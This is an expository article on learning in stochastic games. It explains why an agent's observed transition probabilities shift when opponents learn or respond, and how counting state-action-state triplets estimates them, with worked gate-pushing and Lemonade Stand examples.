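# Learning stochastic games when transitions depend on opponents' responses

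## Stochastic games and the agent's learning problem

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several players who act over many steps in a world that their actions change. At each step, the world is in some state and every player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists later used it to study programs that must learn how to act while other programs are learning too.

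One such program shows the difficulty. Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, describe TeamUP, a planner they first presented in 2010, which plays a repeated game against two rivals whose behaviour it does not know beforehand. After every round TeamUP adds one to a tally: in situation *s* it took action *a*, and situation *s'* came next. From the tally it estimates how likely each next situation is, and it plans on those estimates. But the rivals acted in the same round, and the next situation depends on their choices as well. Suppose that on seven of the ten occasions when the planner stayed where it was, a rival moved to a spot that suited them both. Seven in ten then describes the rival's habits during those ten rounds. It may stop being true once the rival learns something new, switches strategy or reacts to the planner. Munoz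 de Cote and colleagues concede that the transitions are probably non-stationary, meaning that their probabilities change over time. They learn them anyway, because an accurate prediction of the next situation is also a prediction of how the opponents will respond. ("Opponent" here means any other agent in the game, friendly or not.)

Three questions about this kind of learner are why the transition probabilities it observes shift, how it can estimate them from its own experience, and how much a good estimate improves its play.

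### One agent: the Markov decision process

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

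A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but an MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning the agent takes the same action every time it is in the same state. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the crucial result behind reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards.

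The agent usually wants to maximise its expected discounted reward, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Michael Littman interpreted $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues after the current move in his 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. When he tested his programs with $\gamma = 0.9$, he gave each step a one-in-ten chance of ending the game in a draw.

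The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and acts optimally. Values satisfy one equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

A state is worth the immediate reward of its best action plus the discounted worth of the states that may follow, each weighted by its probability. Value iteration solves this equation by starting from any guess at the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. The guesses converge to the true values, and the best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. For example, if the agent's only action in a state earns 1 point and leads back to the same state, then starting from 0 with $\gamma = 0.9$, the guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10.

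The procedure takes $T$ as given. With a wrong $T$ it still converges, but to the best policy for the wrong model.

Littman objected that an MDP can represent other agents only as part of the environment, and so assumes that their behaviour never changes. He called this view "solipsistic". Nearly thirty years later, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) start from the same objection in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, that classical reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment with no adaptive agents.

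### Several agents: the stochastic game

A stochastic game keeps the states of an MDP but gives each of $n$ players its own action set $A_i$ and reward function $R_i$. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists the actions that all players choose in one step. Rewards and transitions now depend on the joint action, so the game has a joint transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$. A stochastic game with one player is an MDP, and one with a single state is a matrix game, which is a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. Bowling and Veloso suggest picturing a stochastic game as a collection of such tables, where the players' choices at one table determine the probabilities of which table comes next.

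The joint transition function is set by the game's rules and stays the same when the players change their behaviour. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction, includes it in the game's "arena", along with the states, actions and rewards, and treats the players' objective separately. An agent that records only its own action $a_i$ instead estimates the induced transition function, which averages over the actions the opponents took.

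Shapley studied a narrow case, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, in which two players have exactly opposed interests, there are finitely many states and actions, and the game has some chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players do. Such a game ends with probability 1, which keeps the expected payoffs finite. Shapley proved that it has a value, the expected payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep from going higher, and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. His method for finding these strategies closely resembles value iteration, but, as Bowling and Veloso point out, it replaces the maximum over the agent's own actions with the solution of a matrix game at each state.

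That replacement changes what "optimal" means. In matching pennies, one player wins a dollar if two coins show the same face and loses a dollar if they differ. Heads wins against an opponent who plays heads but loses against one who plays tails, so no choice is best against every opponent. Shapley's solution, which Littman adopted, is to judge each policy by its result against the opponent that does it the most harm.

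Littman tested the benefits and drawbacks of this caution by training programs to play a two-player soccer game on a small grid. Some used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that ignored the opponent's action. Others used minimax-Q, which stored a value for every pair of actions and assumed the opponent would make the most damaging response. In 100,000 steps against an opponent that moved at random, the Q-learner trained against the same opponent completed 11,300 games and won 99.4% of them. The minimax-Q program with the same training won as large a share but completed only 6,500 games. Littman then froze the policies and trained a new challenger against each. The two minimax-Q policies still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, while the two Q-learning policies won none. He attributed the Q-learning losses largely to deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this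 game has a perfect defence.

Fitting a policy to the current opponent produced high scores as long as that opponent stayed the same. TeamUP's designers want the same kind of gain, a score above what a player can guarantee itself against the worst opponents. To get it, a learner must learn how its actual opponents behave.

### A repeated game read as a stochastic game

In a repeated game, the players face the same matrix game in every round, with the same actions and payoffs. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) defines it as a stochastic game with only one stage game. It therefore has a single state, so there are no transitions between states to learn.

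The players, however, remember earlier play. *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) defines a policy in a repeated game as a function from each possible history of play to a probability for each action. If an opponent's next move depends on the history, a learner needs the history or some summary of it to predict that move, and the summary then serves as a state.

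*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version. The state is the last $M$ joint actions, for some fixed $M$. When the players choose a new joint action, the next state drops the oldest entry and adds the new one at the end, so the joint transition function is deterministic. A learner knows its own action, so its only uncertainty about the next state is what its opponents will choose. Learning transitions in such a game therefore amounts to learning how opponents respond.

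Chakraborty and Stone give an example from rock-paper-scissors, with $M = 1$. In the last round the learner played rock and the opponent played paper, so the state is (rock, paper). Suppose that in this state the opponent plays rock with probability 0.25, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.5. If the learner now plays scissors, the next state is (scissors, rock), (scissors, paper) or (scissors, scissors) with those same probabilities. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, scissors scores 0 on average. Rock would score 0.25, because it beats the opponent's most likely move, and paper would score −0.25. Rock is therefore the best choice for this round alone, but value iteration also accounts for the states that could follow, since the opponent may follow a different rule after (rock, scissors) than after (paper, scissors).

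As long as the opponent keeps to its rule, the learner faces an ordinary MDP. The 2026 paper *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* proves that, against opponents who look back a fixed number of rounds, the learner has a best response that requires looking back no further than they do.

A state that holds the entire history of play leaves nothing out, but Liu and colleagues note that the number of such states grows exponentially with time. Chakraborty and Stone point out a more basic problem, which is that each full history occurs only once in a single run of the game, so a learner can never see what tends to follow it. A short window of recent history recurs often enough for the learner to count what follows it, but it may leave out something the opponent responds to.

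### The Lemonade Stand game

TeamUP was tested on a game that makes this trade-off severe. Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (2011) set out the rules in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*. Three players sell lemonade on the beach of a round island, which has twelve places for a stand, numbered like the hours on a clock. Prices are the same everywhere, and customers walk to the nearest stand. Each night the players simultaneously choose their places for the next day, without communicating, and moving costs nothing. The game lasts 100 days, and a player's score is its total earnings.

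When the stands are all in different places, a player earns the sum of the distances to its clockwise and anticlockwise neighbours. If Alice is at 3 o'clock, Candy at 6 and Bob at 10, the gaps are 3 places from Alice to Candy, 4 from Candy to Bob and 5 from Bob round to Alice. Alice earns 3 + 5 = 8, Candy 3 + 4 = 7 and Bob 4 + 5 = 9. Each gap counts for two players and the gaps add up to 12, so the day's total is 24. The total is the same when players share a place. Two players in the same place get 6 each and the third gets 12, while three in the same place get 8 each.

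| Alice's place | Bob's place | Candy's place | Alice earns | Bob earns | Candy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Put more simply, a player's two rivals cut the circle into two arcs, and a player who stands inside one earns its length. If Alice and Bob stand opposite each other, at 12 and 6, both arcs are 6 places long, so Candy earns 6 in either one. She also earns 6 if she stands in the same place as Alice or Bob. Alice and Bob share the other 18, an average of 9 each, compared with 8 in an equal three-way split. Whichever of them stands farther from Candy earns more.

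This arrangement is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can improve on it by moving alone. Candy scores the same at all twelve places. Alice already stands in the longer of the two arcs between Bob and Candy, or in one of two equal arcs, and the same holds for Bob. A player who picks a place uniformly at random expects at least 6 points a day whatever the other two do, and exactly 6 when they stand opposite each other, so Zinkevich and colleagues call 6 the safe value. A predictable player can score less. For example, if Candy never leaves 2 o'clock, rivals at 1 and 3 can hold her to 2 points a day.

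Two players who want to stand opposite each other must coordinate without communicating. A given pair can do this in 12 ways, counting who stands where, which makes 36 across the three possible pairs. A player can stay put and hope that a rival moves to the opposite side, or move opposite a rival and hope that the rival stays. Both plans depend on predicting how another player will respond.

A hundred days give little data for that forecast. Three players with twelve places each have 1,728 possible joint actions. If the state is just yesterday's joint action, a learner with twelve actions must learn about 20,736 state-action pairs, but it sees only 99 transitions in a full game. Two days of history give almost three million states. TeamUP uses a much coarser state that describes whether each player has been standing still or following someone.

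## Why an agent's transitions change when others respond

### The induced transition function

An agent that records only its own actions observes an average over choices it does not record. To see what can move that average, take agent $i$ in state $s$. It picks an action $a_i$, and at the same moment the opponents pick theirs, which together form the list $a_{-i}$. The rules of the game then draw the next state, which is $s'$ with probability $T(s,(a_i,a_{-i}),s')$. Because everyone chooses at once, the opponents cannot react to $a_i$ within the step, so the probability of their choice depends on $s$ but not on $a_i$. Multiplying the probability of each possible $a_{-i}$ by the probability that it leads to $s'$, and adding up the products, gives the induced transition function:

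$$T_i(s,a_i,s') = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\;T(s,(a_i,a_{-i}),s')$$

Here $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)$ is the probability that the opponents choose $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. If they choose independently, it is the product of their individual probabilities, as in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024).

Suppose a heavy gate stands closed. At each step it opens with probability 0.9 if two agents push it, 0.2 if only one pushes and 0 if neither does. Once open, it swings shut at the next step. If the partner pushes with probability $q$, an agent that pushes will open the gate with probability

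$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.7q$$

The induced probability is 0.76 with a partner who pushes eight times in ten and 0.27 with one who pushes once in ten, even though the gate is the same. The factor 0.7 is the difference the partner's push makes, so the induced probability can vary widely here, but only between 0.2 and 0.9.

The joint transition function stays fixed, so any change over time must come from the opponents' policies, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same distinction between the objective environment, which is static, and one agent's "perspective environment", which includes the other agents and their learning rules. An agent's expected reward can rise or fall while its own policy stays the same, because another agent has updated its policy.

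Single-agent learning has a milder version of this problem. As a lone learner changes its policy, the states it visits change, and so do its estimates of each state's value. But the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, stays fixed, so transition counts remain valid however the learner behaves. When other agents are learning too, changes in their policies can make those counts outdated.

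### Fixed, drifting and responsive opponents

If every opponent chooses actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, each term in the sum is constant and the agent faces an ordinary MDP. Even if the opponents play randomly or badly, the agent can learn $T_i$ from enough experience and then use value iteration to find its best response.

Now suppose the partner at the gate tires. It pushes with probability 0.8 in the first round and 0.01 less in each later round, whatever the agent does. The agent's chance of opening the gate with a push falls from 0.76 in round 1 to 0.41 in round 51. These transitions are non-stationary but still Markov, because the round number, state and action determine the probability of each next state, regardless of what else happened in earlier rounds. The harm from this drift depends on its speed. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in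 *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, observe that past experience becomes irrelevant in a completely chaotic environment, but that an agent can still learn in some changing environments.

An agent that does not know the timetable may need to remember past actions to predict the next one. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows this. In its Prediction Game, each of four agents sees its two neighbours' previous actions, picks an action and guesses what the others will do. All share a reward for accurate guesses. In one version, two of the four were simple programs that ignored the other agents and cycled through the actions, repeating each a set number of times and starting every episode at a random point. Suppose such a program repeats each action three times and has just played action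 1. An observer who sees only that action can expect another 1 two times out of three, but an observer who remembers three 1s in a row knows that action 2 comes next. Neural networks with a memory learned to predict the cycles, networks without one did worse, and networks that received no observations failed. The history was useful even though the programs did not respond to the learners, because it revealed where each program was in its cycle.

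When an opponent responds to the agent's behavior, the agent's past actions affect its transition probabilities. Suppose the partner pushes with probability 0.9 if the agent pushed the last time the gate was closed, and with probability 0.1 if it did not. The agent's push then opens the gate with probability 0.83 if it pushed the previous time and 0.27 if it rested. If the agent estimates the effect of pushing in the closed state by counting outcomes, its estimate will therefore depend on its own habits. An agent that always pushes will estimate 0.83. One that alternates between pushing and resting will estimate 0.27, because each of its pushes follows a rest, and it may conclude that pushing is hardly worth the effort, even though steady pushing would succeed much more often.

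In the formula, the opponents' probabilities become $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h)$, where $h$ is the history of play. The same action can then have different consequences after two histories that end in the same state, so the transitions are not Markov from the agent's point of view. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe the same effect: past play influences the other agents' choices, and those choices alter the transition probabilities when the agent returns to a state. The game is still Markov in the joint action, but the agent can no longer tell from the current state what the others are likely to do. One remedy, discussed in a later section, is to include more of the history in the state.

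Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this kind of change "endogenous non-stationarity" and apply it to deployed AI systems. When an employer begins to screen applicants by algorithm, for instance, candidates may adjust their résumés, and the algorithm then screens a different population from the one it was trained on. They argue that exploitation undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits regularities in old data, the more reason others have to behave differently. How quickly this happens must depend on the opponents. Some will not notice the exploitation, and the partner at the gate responds to steady pushing by helping more.

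### A theorem about partners who learn

The responsive partner at the gate follows a fixed rule. Learning makes an agent responsive as well, since what it learns depends on what others did while it was learning. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, turned that intuition into a theorem about independent learners, meaning agents that see neither the actions nor the rewards of the others. For such an agent, the environment is not Markov if three conditions hold:

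- At least one other agent is learning.
- Different pasts that lead this other agent to different policies can actually occur. Laurent and colleagues speak of "divergent learning paths".
- The other agent's actions affect what the first agent observes.

To see why these are enough, suppose two histories end in the same state but have taught the other agent different policies. The other agent then chooses its actions with different probabilities after each history. Because those actions affect what the first agent observes, its probabilities of seeing each next state also differ, and it cannot tell from the current state which history occurred.

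If the partner at the gate is also learning, two exploratory steps by the agent can be enough to make it stop pushing. Suppose the partner earns 1 point when the gate opens and 0 when it stays shut. It keeps an estimate of what each action earns and takes the action with the higher estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the points it received. Early in its learning, it estimates 0.60 for pushing and 0.50 for resting, so it pushes. The agent then explores, trying an action other than the one it currently thinks best. It rests, and the gate stays shut. The partner cannot see that the agent rested, so it lowers its estimate for pushing to 0.54. When the agent explores a second time and rests again, the estimate falls to 0.486, below the estimate for resting, so the partner rests on the next step.

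| Moment | Partner's estimate for pushing | Partner's estimate for resting | Partner's choice | Probability that a push by the agent opens the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent explores | 0.60 | 0.50 | Push | 0.9 |
| After one exploratory action | 0.54 | 0.50 | Push | 0.9 |
| After two exploratory actions | 0.486 | 0.50 | Rest | 0.2 |

The second drop puts the partner's estimate for pushing just below 0.50. This small change cuts the agent's chance of opening the gate from 0.9 to 0.2, even though its action and the state are the same. If the agent had explored only once, its chance would still be 0.9.

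An agent can take an exploratory action without changing its policy, but if the others adapt to that action too quickly, they disrupt one another's learning in turn. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. It gets worse with more agents. If each of $n$ agents independently explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one is exploring is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 19% for two agents and 52% for seven.

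Cooperating agents can temporarily suspend the first of the theorem's conditions. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, describe a method of Arslan and Yüksel's in which all players keep their strategies fixed during shared exploration phases, so that each learns in a stationary environment. A player cannot count on unknown rivals to coordinate in this way.

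Without the Markov property, the usual proof that learning will succeed no longer applies, but learning may still succeed. Albrecht and colleagues compared two methods on a task in which two agents collect items on an 11-by-11 grid, one of which they can lift only together. Independent Q-learners, which ignored each other, learned faster than a single central learner that chose both agents' actions, because each had only 6 actions to try in a state rather than 36. Both methods eventually found the best joint policy. However, Albrecht and colleagues also report a theoretical analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) in which idealised independent Q-learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can behave chaotically and never settle, though their average reward is higher than at the game's equilibrium.

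Even when learners settle, what they have learned may work only with the partners they settled with. When all four agents in the Prediction Game learned together, the networks with memory scored 9.97, and networks that received no observations scored about 9. The agents had fallen into fixed patterns of action, so observations added little. Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed policies. The networks with memory dropped to 4.80, and the others fell to between 4.0 and 4.7.

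### Games in which the transitions stay fixed

The induced transition function simplifies when the opponents' actions do not affect the next state. In a single-controller game, one player's action alone sets the transition probabilities, although everyone's actions may affect the rewards. For the controller, $T(s,(a_i,a_{-i}),s')$ is the same for every $a_{-i}$, so it factors out of the sum. The opponents' probabilities add up to 1, which leaves $T_i$ equal to $T$. The controller's tally of transitions therefore stays valid even if the opponents learn, drift or respond. It also needs fewer entries. In a two-player game with twelve actions per player, it has 12 entries in each state rather than 144.

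The controller's rewards can still change. In an example from *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016), the controller has two actions in one of the states. If its opponent plays a certain action with probability $p$, the controller's actions give average immediate rewards of $4+5p$ and $5-2p$. The first gives more when $p$ is above 1/7 and the second when it is below, although the transition probabilities do not depend on $p$. Sayin and colleagues therefore warn that even in these games, the environment remains non-stationary for a player whose opponents change strategy. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Near-optimal polynomial time algorithm for learning in certain classes of stochastic games*, note that an opponent can also hide part of the payoff table from the controller by rarely playing certain actions. Their algorithm still achieves a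 near-optimal return in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

The other players, by contrast, meet states that depend entirely on the controller's policy, so their induced transitions shift whenever the controller learns. Their own actions don't affect the next state, so they can safely ignore it as long as the controller does not react to them. In *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022), these players therefore consider only immediate rewards. In *Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), Qiu and colleagues also give the second player no transition model, but that player must still estimate how often the controller will reach each state.

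Such games can be hard to solve even when transitions are fixed. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies shared plans that recommend actions to all players and that no player would gain by rejecting in advance. If the recommendations may depend only on the current state, finding such a plan is PPAD-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even with two players, two actions each and a single controller. If the players may also use a shared random number drawn at the start, ordinary learning methods find a plan efficiently, because only the controller's policy affects how often the game visits each state.

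Control of the transitions can also pass from player to player. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (2022) defines games with turn-based controllers, in which each state has one player whose action sets the transition probabilities. An agent's transition counts are then reliable in the states it controls. In states another player controls, the counts reflect how that player tends to act. Planning several steps ahead usually requires estimates from both kinds of state.

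Another way to keep the transitions fixed is to give every player a separate piece of the world. In a game with independent chains, each player $i$ has its own state $s_i$, which only its own action can influence, and the joint transition function is a product:

$$T(s,\mathbf{a},s') = \prod_{i} P_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')$$

Summing over the other players' next states leaves only player $i$'s factor, since each of the other factors sums to 1. Player $i$'s own state therefore moves with probability $P_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ whatever the others do, and the player can learn this probability from its own counts. Players affect one another only through their rewards. Studies have applied such games to wireless networks, energy management and teams of robots, where each device has its own dynamics but shares a channel, a price or a task. For robots, the model is inaccurate when they can block one another's way.

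If five players each have ten states and four actions, a player's own table has 40 state-action pairs, while the joint table has 102.4 million. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, proves that players can learn in these games while seeing only their own states, actions and payoffs. Earlier methods held policies fixed for long episodes so that players could collect clean data. Etesami's players update after every step, but each revises its range of plausible transition probabilities only when the count for one of its state-action pairs reaches the next power of two. If the chains mix well enough, a player's average regret against any fixed policy, given how the others actually played, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, so playing four times as long roughly halves it. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium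 requires a further stability condition on the rewards.

Even with independent chains, a player that cannot see its own state clearly still needs history. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026), each player receives only noisy observations of its state and infers that state from a window of recent observations and actions. The players reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating, and the resources required do not grow exponentially with the number of players. The proof requires that old information quickly lose its relevance and that a single common function capture the players' incentives, as it does when everyone has the same reward.

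### Recording the joint action

In most games the opponents' actions affect the next state, but an agent that can see those actions may still separate the game's rules from the opponents' behaviour by counting what followed each joint action. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) does this for two-player games with opposed interests. In each state, the learner records where the game went after each joint action. Until a joint action has enough records in that state, the learner assumes it yields the highest possible reward, which encourages the learner to try unfamiliar situations. The opponent's policy affects how often each joint action occurs but not what tends to follow it, so the old records stay valid when the opponent's behaviour changes.

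At the gate, an agent that notes whether its partner pushed needs to learn the figures 0.9 and 0.2 only once. If the partner goes from pushing eight times in ten to once in ten, the agent has to revise only its estimate of how often the partner pushes. But it needs that estimate to decide whether pushing is worthwhile, and the joint records do not supply it. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that an agent cannot predict its adversary's choices "with any accuracy", so their learner plans for the worst case. It comes close to the reward it can guarantee itself against any opponent, but gives up any extra reward it could have earned by predicting its actual opponent.

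Records of joint actions also take a lot of memory. In a comparison by Matignon and colleagues with seven agents and six actions each, agents that ignore one another store 42 values per state in total, while an agent that distinguishes every joint action stores 279,936. In robotics, an agent must also often infer what the others did from unreliable sensors, so their survey focuses on learners that don't observe the others' actions.

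The Lemonade Stand game avoids that last obstacle, since every player can see all the stands. Joint records would still not help there, because a player already knows the joint transition function and is uncertain only about its rivals' choices.

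## Estimating transitions by counting state-action-state triplets

An agent can estimate its induced transition function from what it sees at every step: the state it was in, the action it took and the state that followed. Let $N(s,a,s')$ be the triplet count, the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in $s'$. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times it took $a$ in $s$ at all. The estimate is the share of those occasions that ended in $s'$:

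$$\hat T(s,a,s') = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

An agent that has pushed the closed gate 40 times and seen it open 30 times estimates that a push opens it with probability 0.75. TeamUP learns from such counts, and the same ratio of counts appears in recent theory such as *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026).

When the opponents' behaviour is fixed, how often the agent chooses each action does not affect the estimate it eventually reaches. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) explains this using long-run frequencies. The share of all steps on which a triplet occurs equals the share on which the agent takes $a$ in $s$, multiplied by the transition probability. Dividing the first share by the second therefore gives the transition probability. An agent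 that pushes nine times in ten and one that pushes once in ten will reach the same estimate, though the second needs more time.

The ratio's denominator is zero for an action the agent has never tried, and methods differ in what estimate they use instead. Jordan and Kamgarpour set both the transition estimates and the reward estimate to zero. Rewards in their games are never negative, so an untried action gets the lowest possible estimated value, and players might never try it if the method did not make them act at random some of the time.

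A Bayesian learner starts from a prior belief about the probabilities and updates it after each transition. With the usual choice, a Dirichlet prior, this amounts to adding imaginary visits to the counts. If there are $m$ possible next states and the learner adds $\alpha$ imaginary visits to each, its estimate is

$$\frac{N(s,a,s')+\alpha}{N(s,a)+\alpha m}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that has never pushed the gate estimates a 1/2 probability that it will open. After one successful push, the estimate is 2/3, while the plain ratio is 1. After 29 openings in 40 pushes, the estimate is 0.714 and the plain ratio is 0.725, so the prior has little effect.

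The prior can also outweigh the data. Suppose a game has 1,728 possible next states and an action has led to the same one on all ten tries. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate for that state is 0.006, because the prior adds 1,728 imaginary visits to the ten real ones. With $\alpha = 1/1728$, which adds one imaginary visit in total, the estimate is 0.91.

*Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) applies a Bayesian table of this kind to bargaining between two players. The next state describes the opponent, so the transition table is also the learner's model of how the opponent reacts to each action. The method assumes that the probabilities of these reactions stay fixed over time.

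### How many visits a reliable estimate takes

If the transition probabilities really are fixed, a concentration bound tells the learner how far its estimate may be from the truth. Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved a widely used one in 2003. Suppose a learner makes $n$ independent draws from a fixed distribution $p$ over $m$ next states, and $\hat p$ is the distribution it observes. In the form given by *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019), the bound is

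$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; (2^m-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The total error $\|\hat p-p\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities of all next states. With only two next states, overestimating one probability underestimates the other by the same amount, so a total error of 0.2 means each probability is off by 0.1.

With two possible next states, keeping the total error below 0.2 with 95% confidence requires $2e^{-0.02n} \le 0.05$, so $n \ge \ln(40)/0.02 \approx 184.4$, or 185 visits. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows that for two next states the bound coincides with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. As a check, the formula $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, gives an error of 0.1997 at 185 visits.

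The number rises quickly when the learner wants more:

| Requirement, at 95% confidence | Visits needed to each state-action pair |
|---|---|
| Two next states, total error 0.2 | 185 |
| Ten next states, total error 0.2 | 497 |
| Two next states, total error 0.1 | 738 |
| Two next states, total error 0.2, for 100 pairs at once | 415 |

These figures are conservative because the bound must hold for every possible distribution. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates Weissman's result in a sharper form that needs less data when the probabilities are uneven. If the gate opens nine times in ten, the requirement falls from 185 visits to 135. But a learner can use the lower figure only if it already knows that the probability is that far from one half.

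The bound is very loose for small samples. In the opening example, a rival moved to a convenient spot on seven of ten occasions. With ten visits, each estimated probability may be off by up to 0.43, so the rival's true rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1. A full Lemonade Stand game has 99 transitions, and even if they all came from a single state-action pair, the estimates could still be off by up to 0.14. A planner in that game therefore has to act on estimates much rougher than is advisable in theory.

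### What the counts measure when opponents change

The bound assumes that every visit draws from the same distribution. If the opponents change their behaviour, the induced transition function at step $t$ is some $T_t$ that differs from the one before. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) identifies what the ratio of counts then estimates:

$$\bar T(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} T_t(s,a,s')$$

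This is an average of past transition functions, each weighted by the number of visits the agent made while that function applied.

Suppose the agent's partner at the gate pushes during the agent's first 30 pushes and rests during the next 10. The gate opens with probability 0.9 in the first period and 0.2 in the second. On average, it opens 27 times in the first period and 2 times in the second, so the agent's expected estimate is 29/40, or 0.725. This is too low for the first period and far too high for the second.

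More data from the first period would make the current estimate worse. The table shows the results when the agent pushes 10, 30 or 300 times before the partner stops.

| Pushes while the probability is 0.9 | Expected estimate after 10 pushes at 0.2 | Pushes at 0.2 before the expected estimate falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.725 | 180 |
| 300 | 0.877 | 1,800 |

The agent needs six new visits for every old one before its estimate comes within 0.1 of the truth. The concentration bound also gives it false confidence. At 40 visits, the bound puts the probability within 0.21 of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.725 gives a range of 0.51 to 0.94. At 310 visits, an estimate of 0.877 gives a narrower range of 0.80 to 0.95. Both ranges exclude the true current value of 0.2, and the range based on more visits is further from that value.

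*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* therefore adds a margin to the range, so that the learner also considers probabilities further from the average. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) counts only transitions from a recent window of episodes and adds a margin for how far the probabilities could have drifted within that window. To set such a margin well, a learner needs some idea of how fast its opponents change.

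Since visits determine the weights, the agent's own choices affect how long an old period dominates the estimate. Suppose the partner rested during the first 30 pushes and then started to help. An agent that had already concluded that pushing was not worth the effort would stop pushing and never collect the records that could correct that conclusion.

With a responsive opponent, the error can be permanent. The partner from the previous section usually copies the agent's last choice, so a push opens the gate with probability 0.83 if the agent pushed last time and 0.27 if it rested. If the agent decides by flipping a coin, half of its pushes follow a push and half follow a rest, so its estimate converges to 0.55, which is too low for an agent that plans to push every time. Trivedi and colleagues write the transition probabilities as $P_\pi$ to show that they depend on the agent's policy $\pi$.

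Adding the agent's previous action to the state would separate the two cases here, but any state that omits relevant history causes an error that more episodes cannot remove. Jordan and Kamgarpour split the error of their estimates into two parts. One comes from chance and shrinks as the players collect more episodes. The other comes from cutting history off after $m$ steps and is at most $(1-\rho)^{m-1}$, where $\rho$ measures how quickly old information loses its relevance. With $\rho = 0.5$, this bound is 0.25 for a window of three steps and about 0.03 for six.

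### R-MAX: a table by joint action

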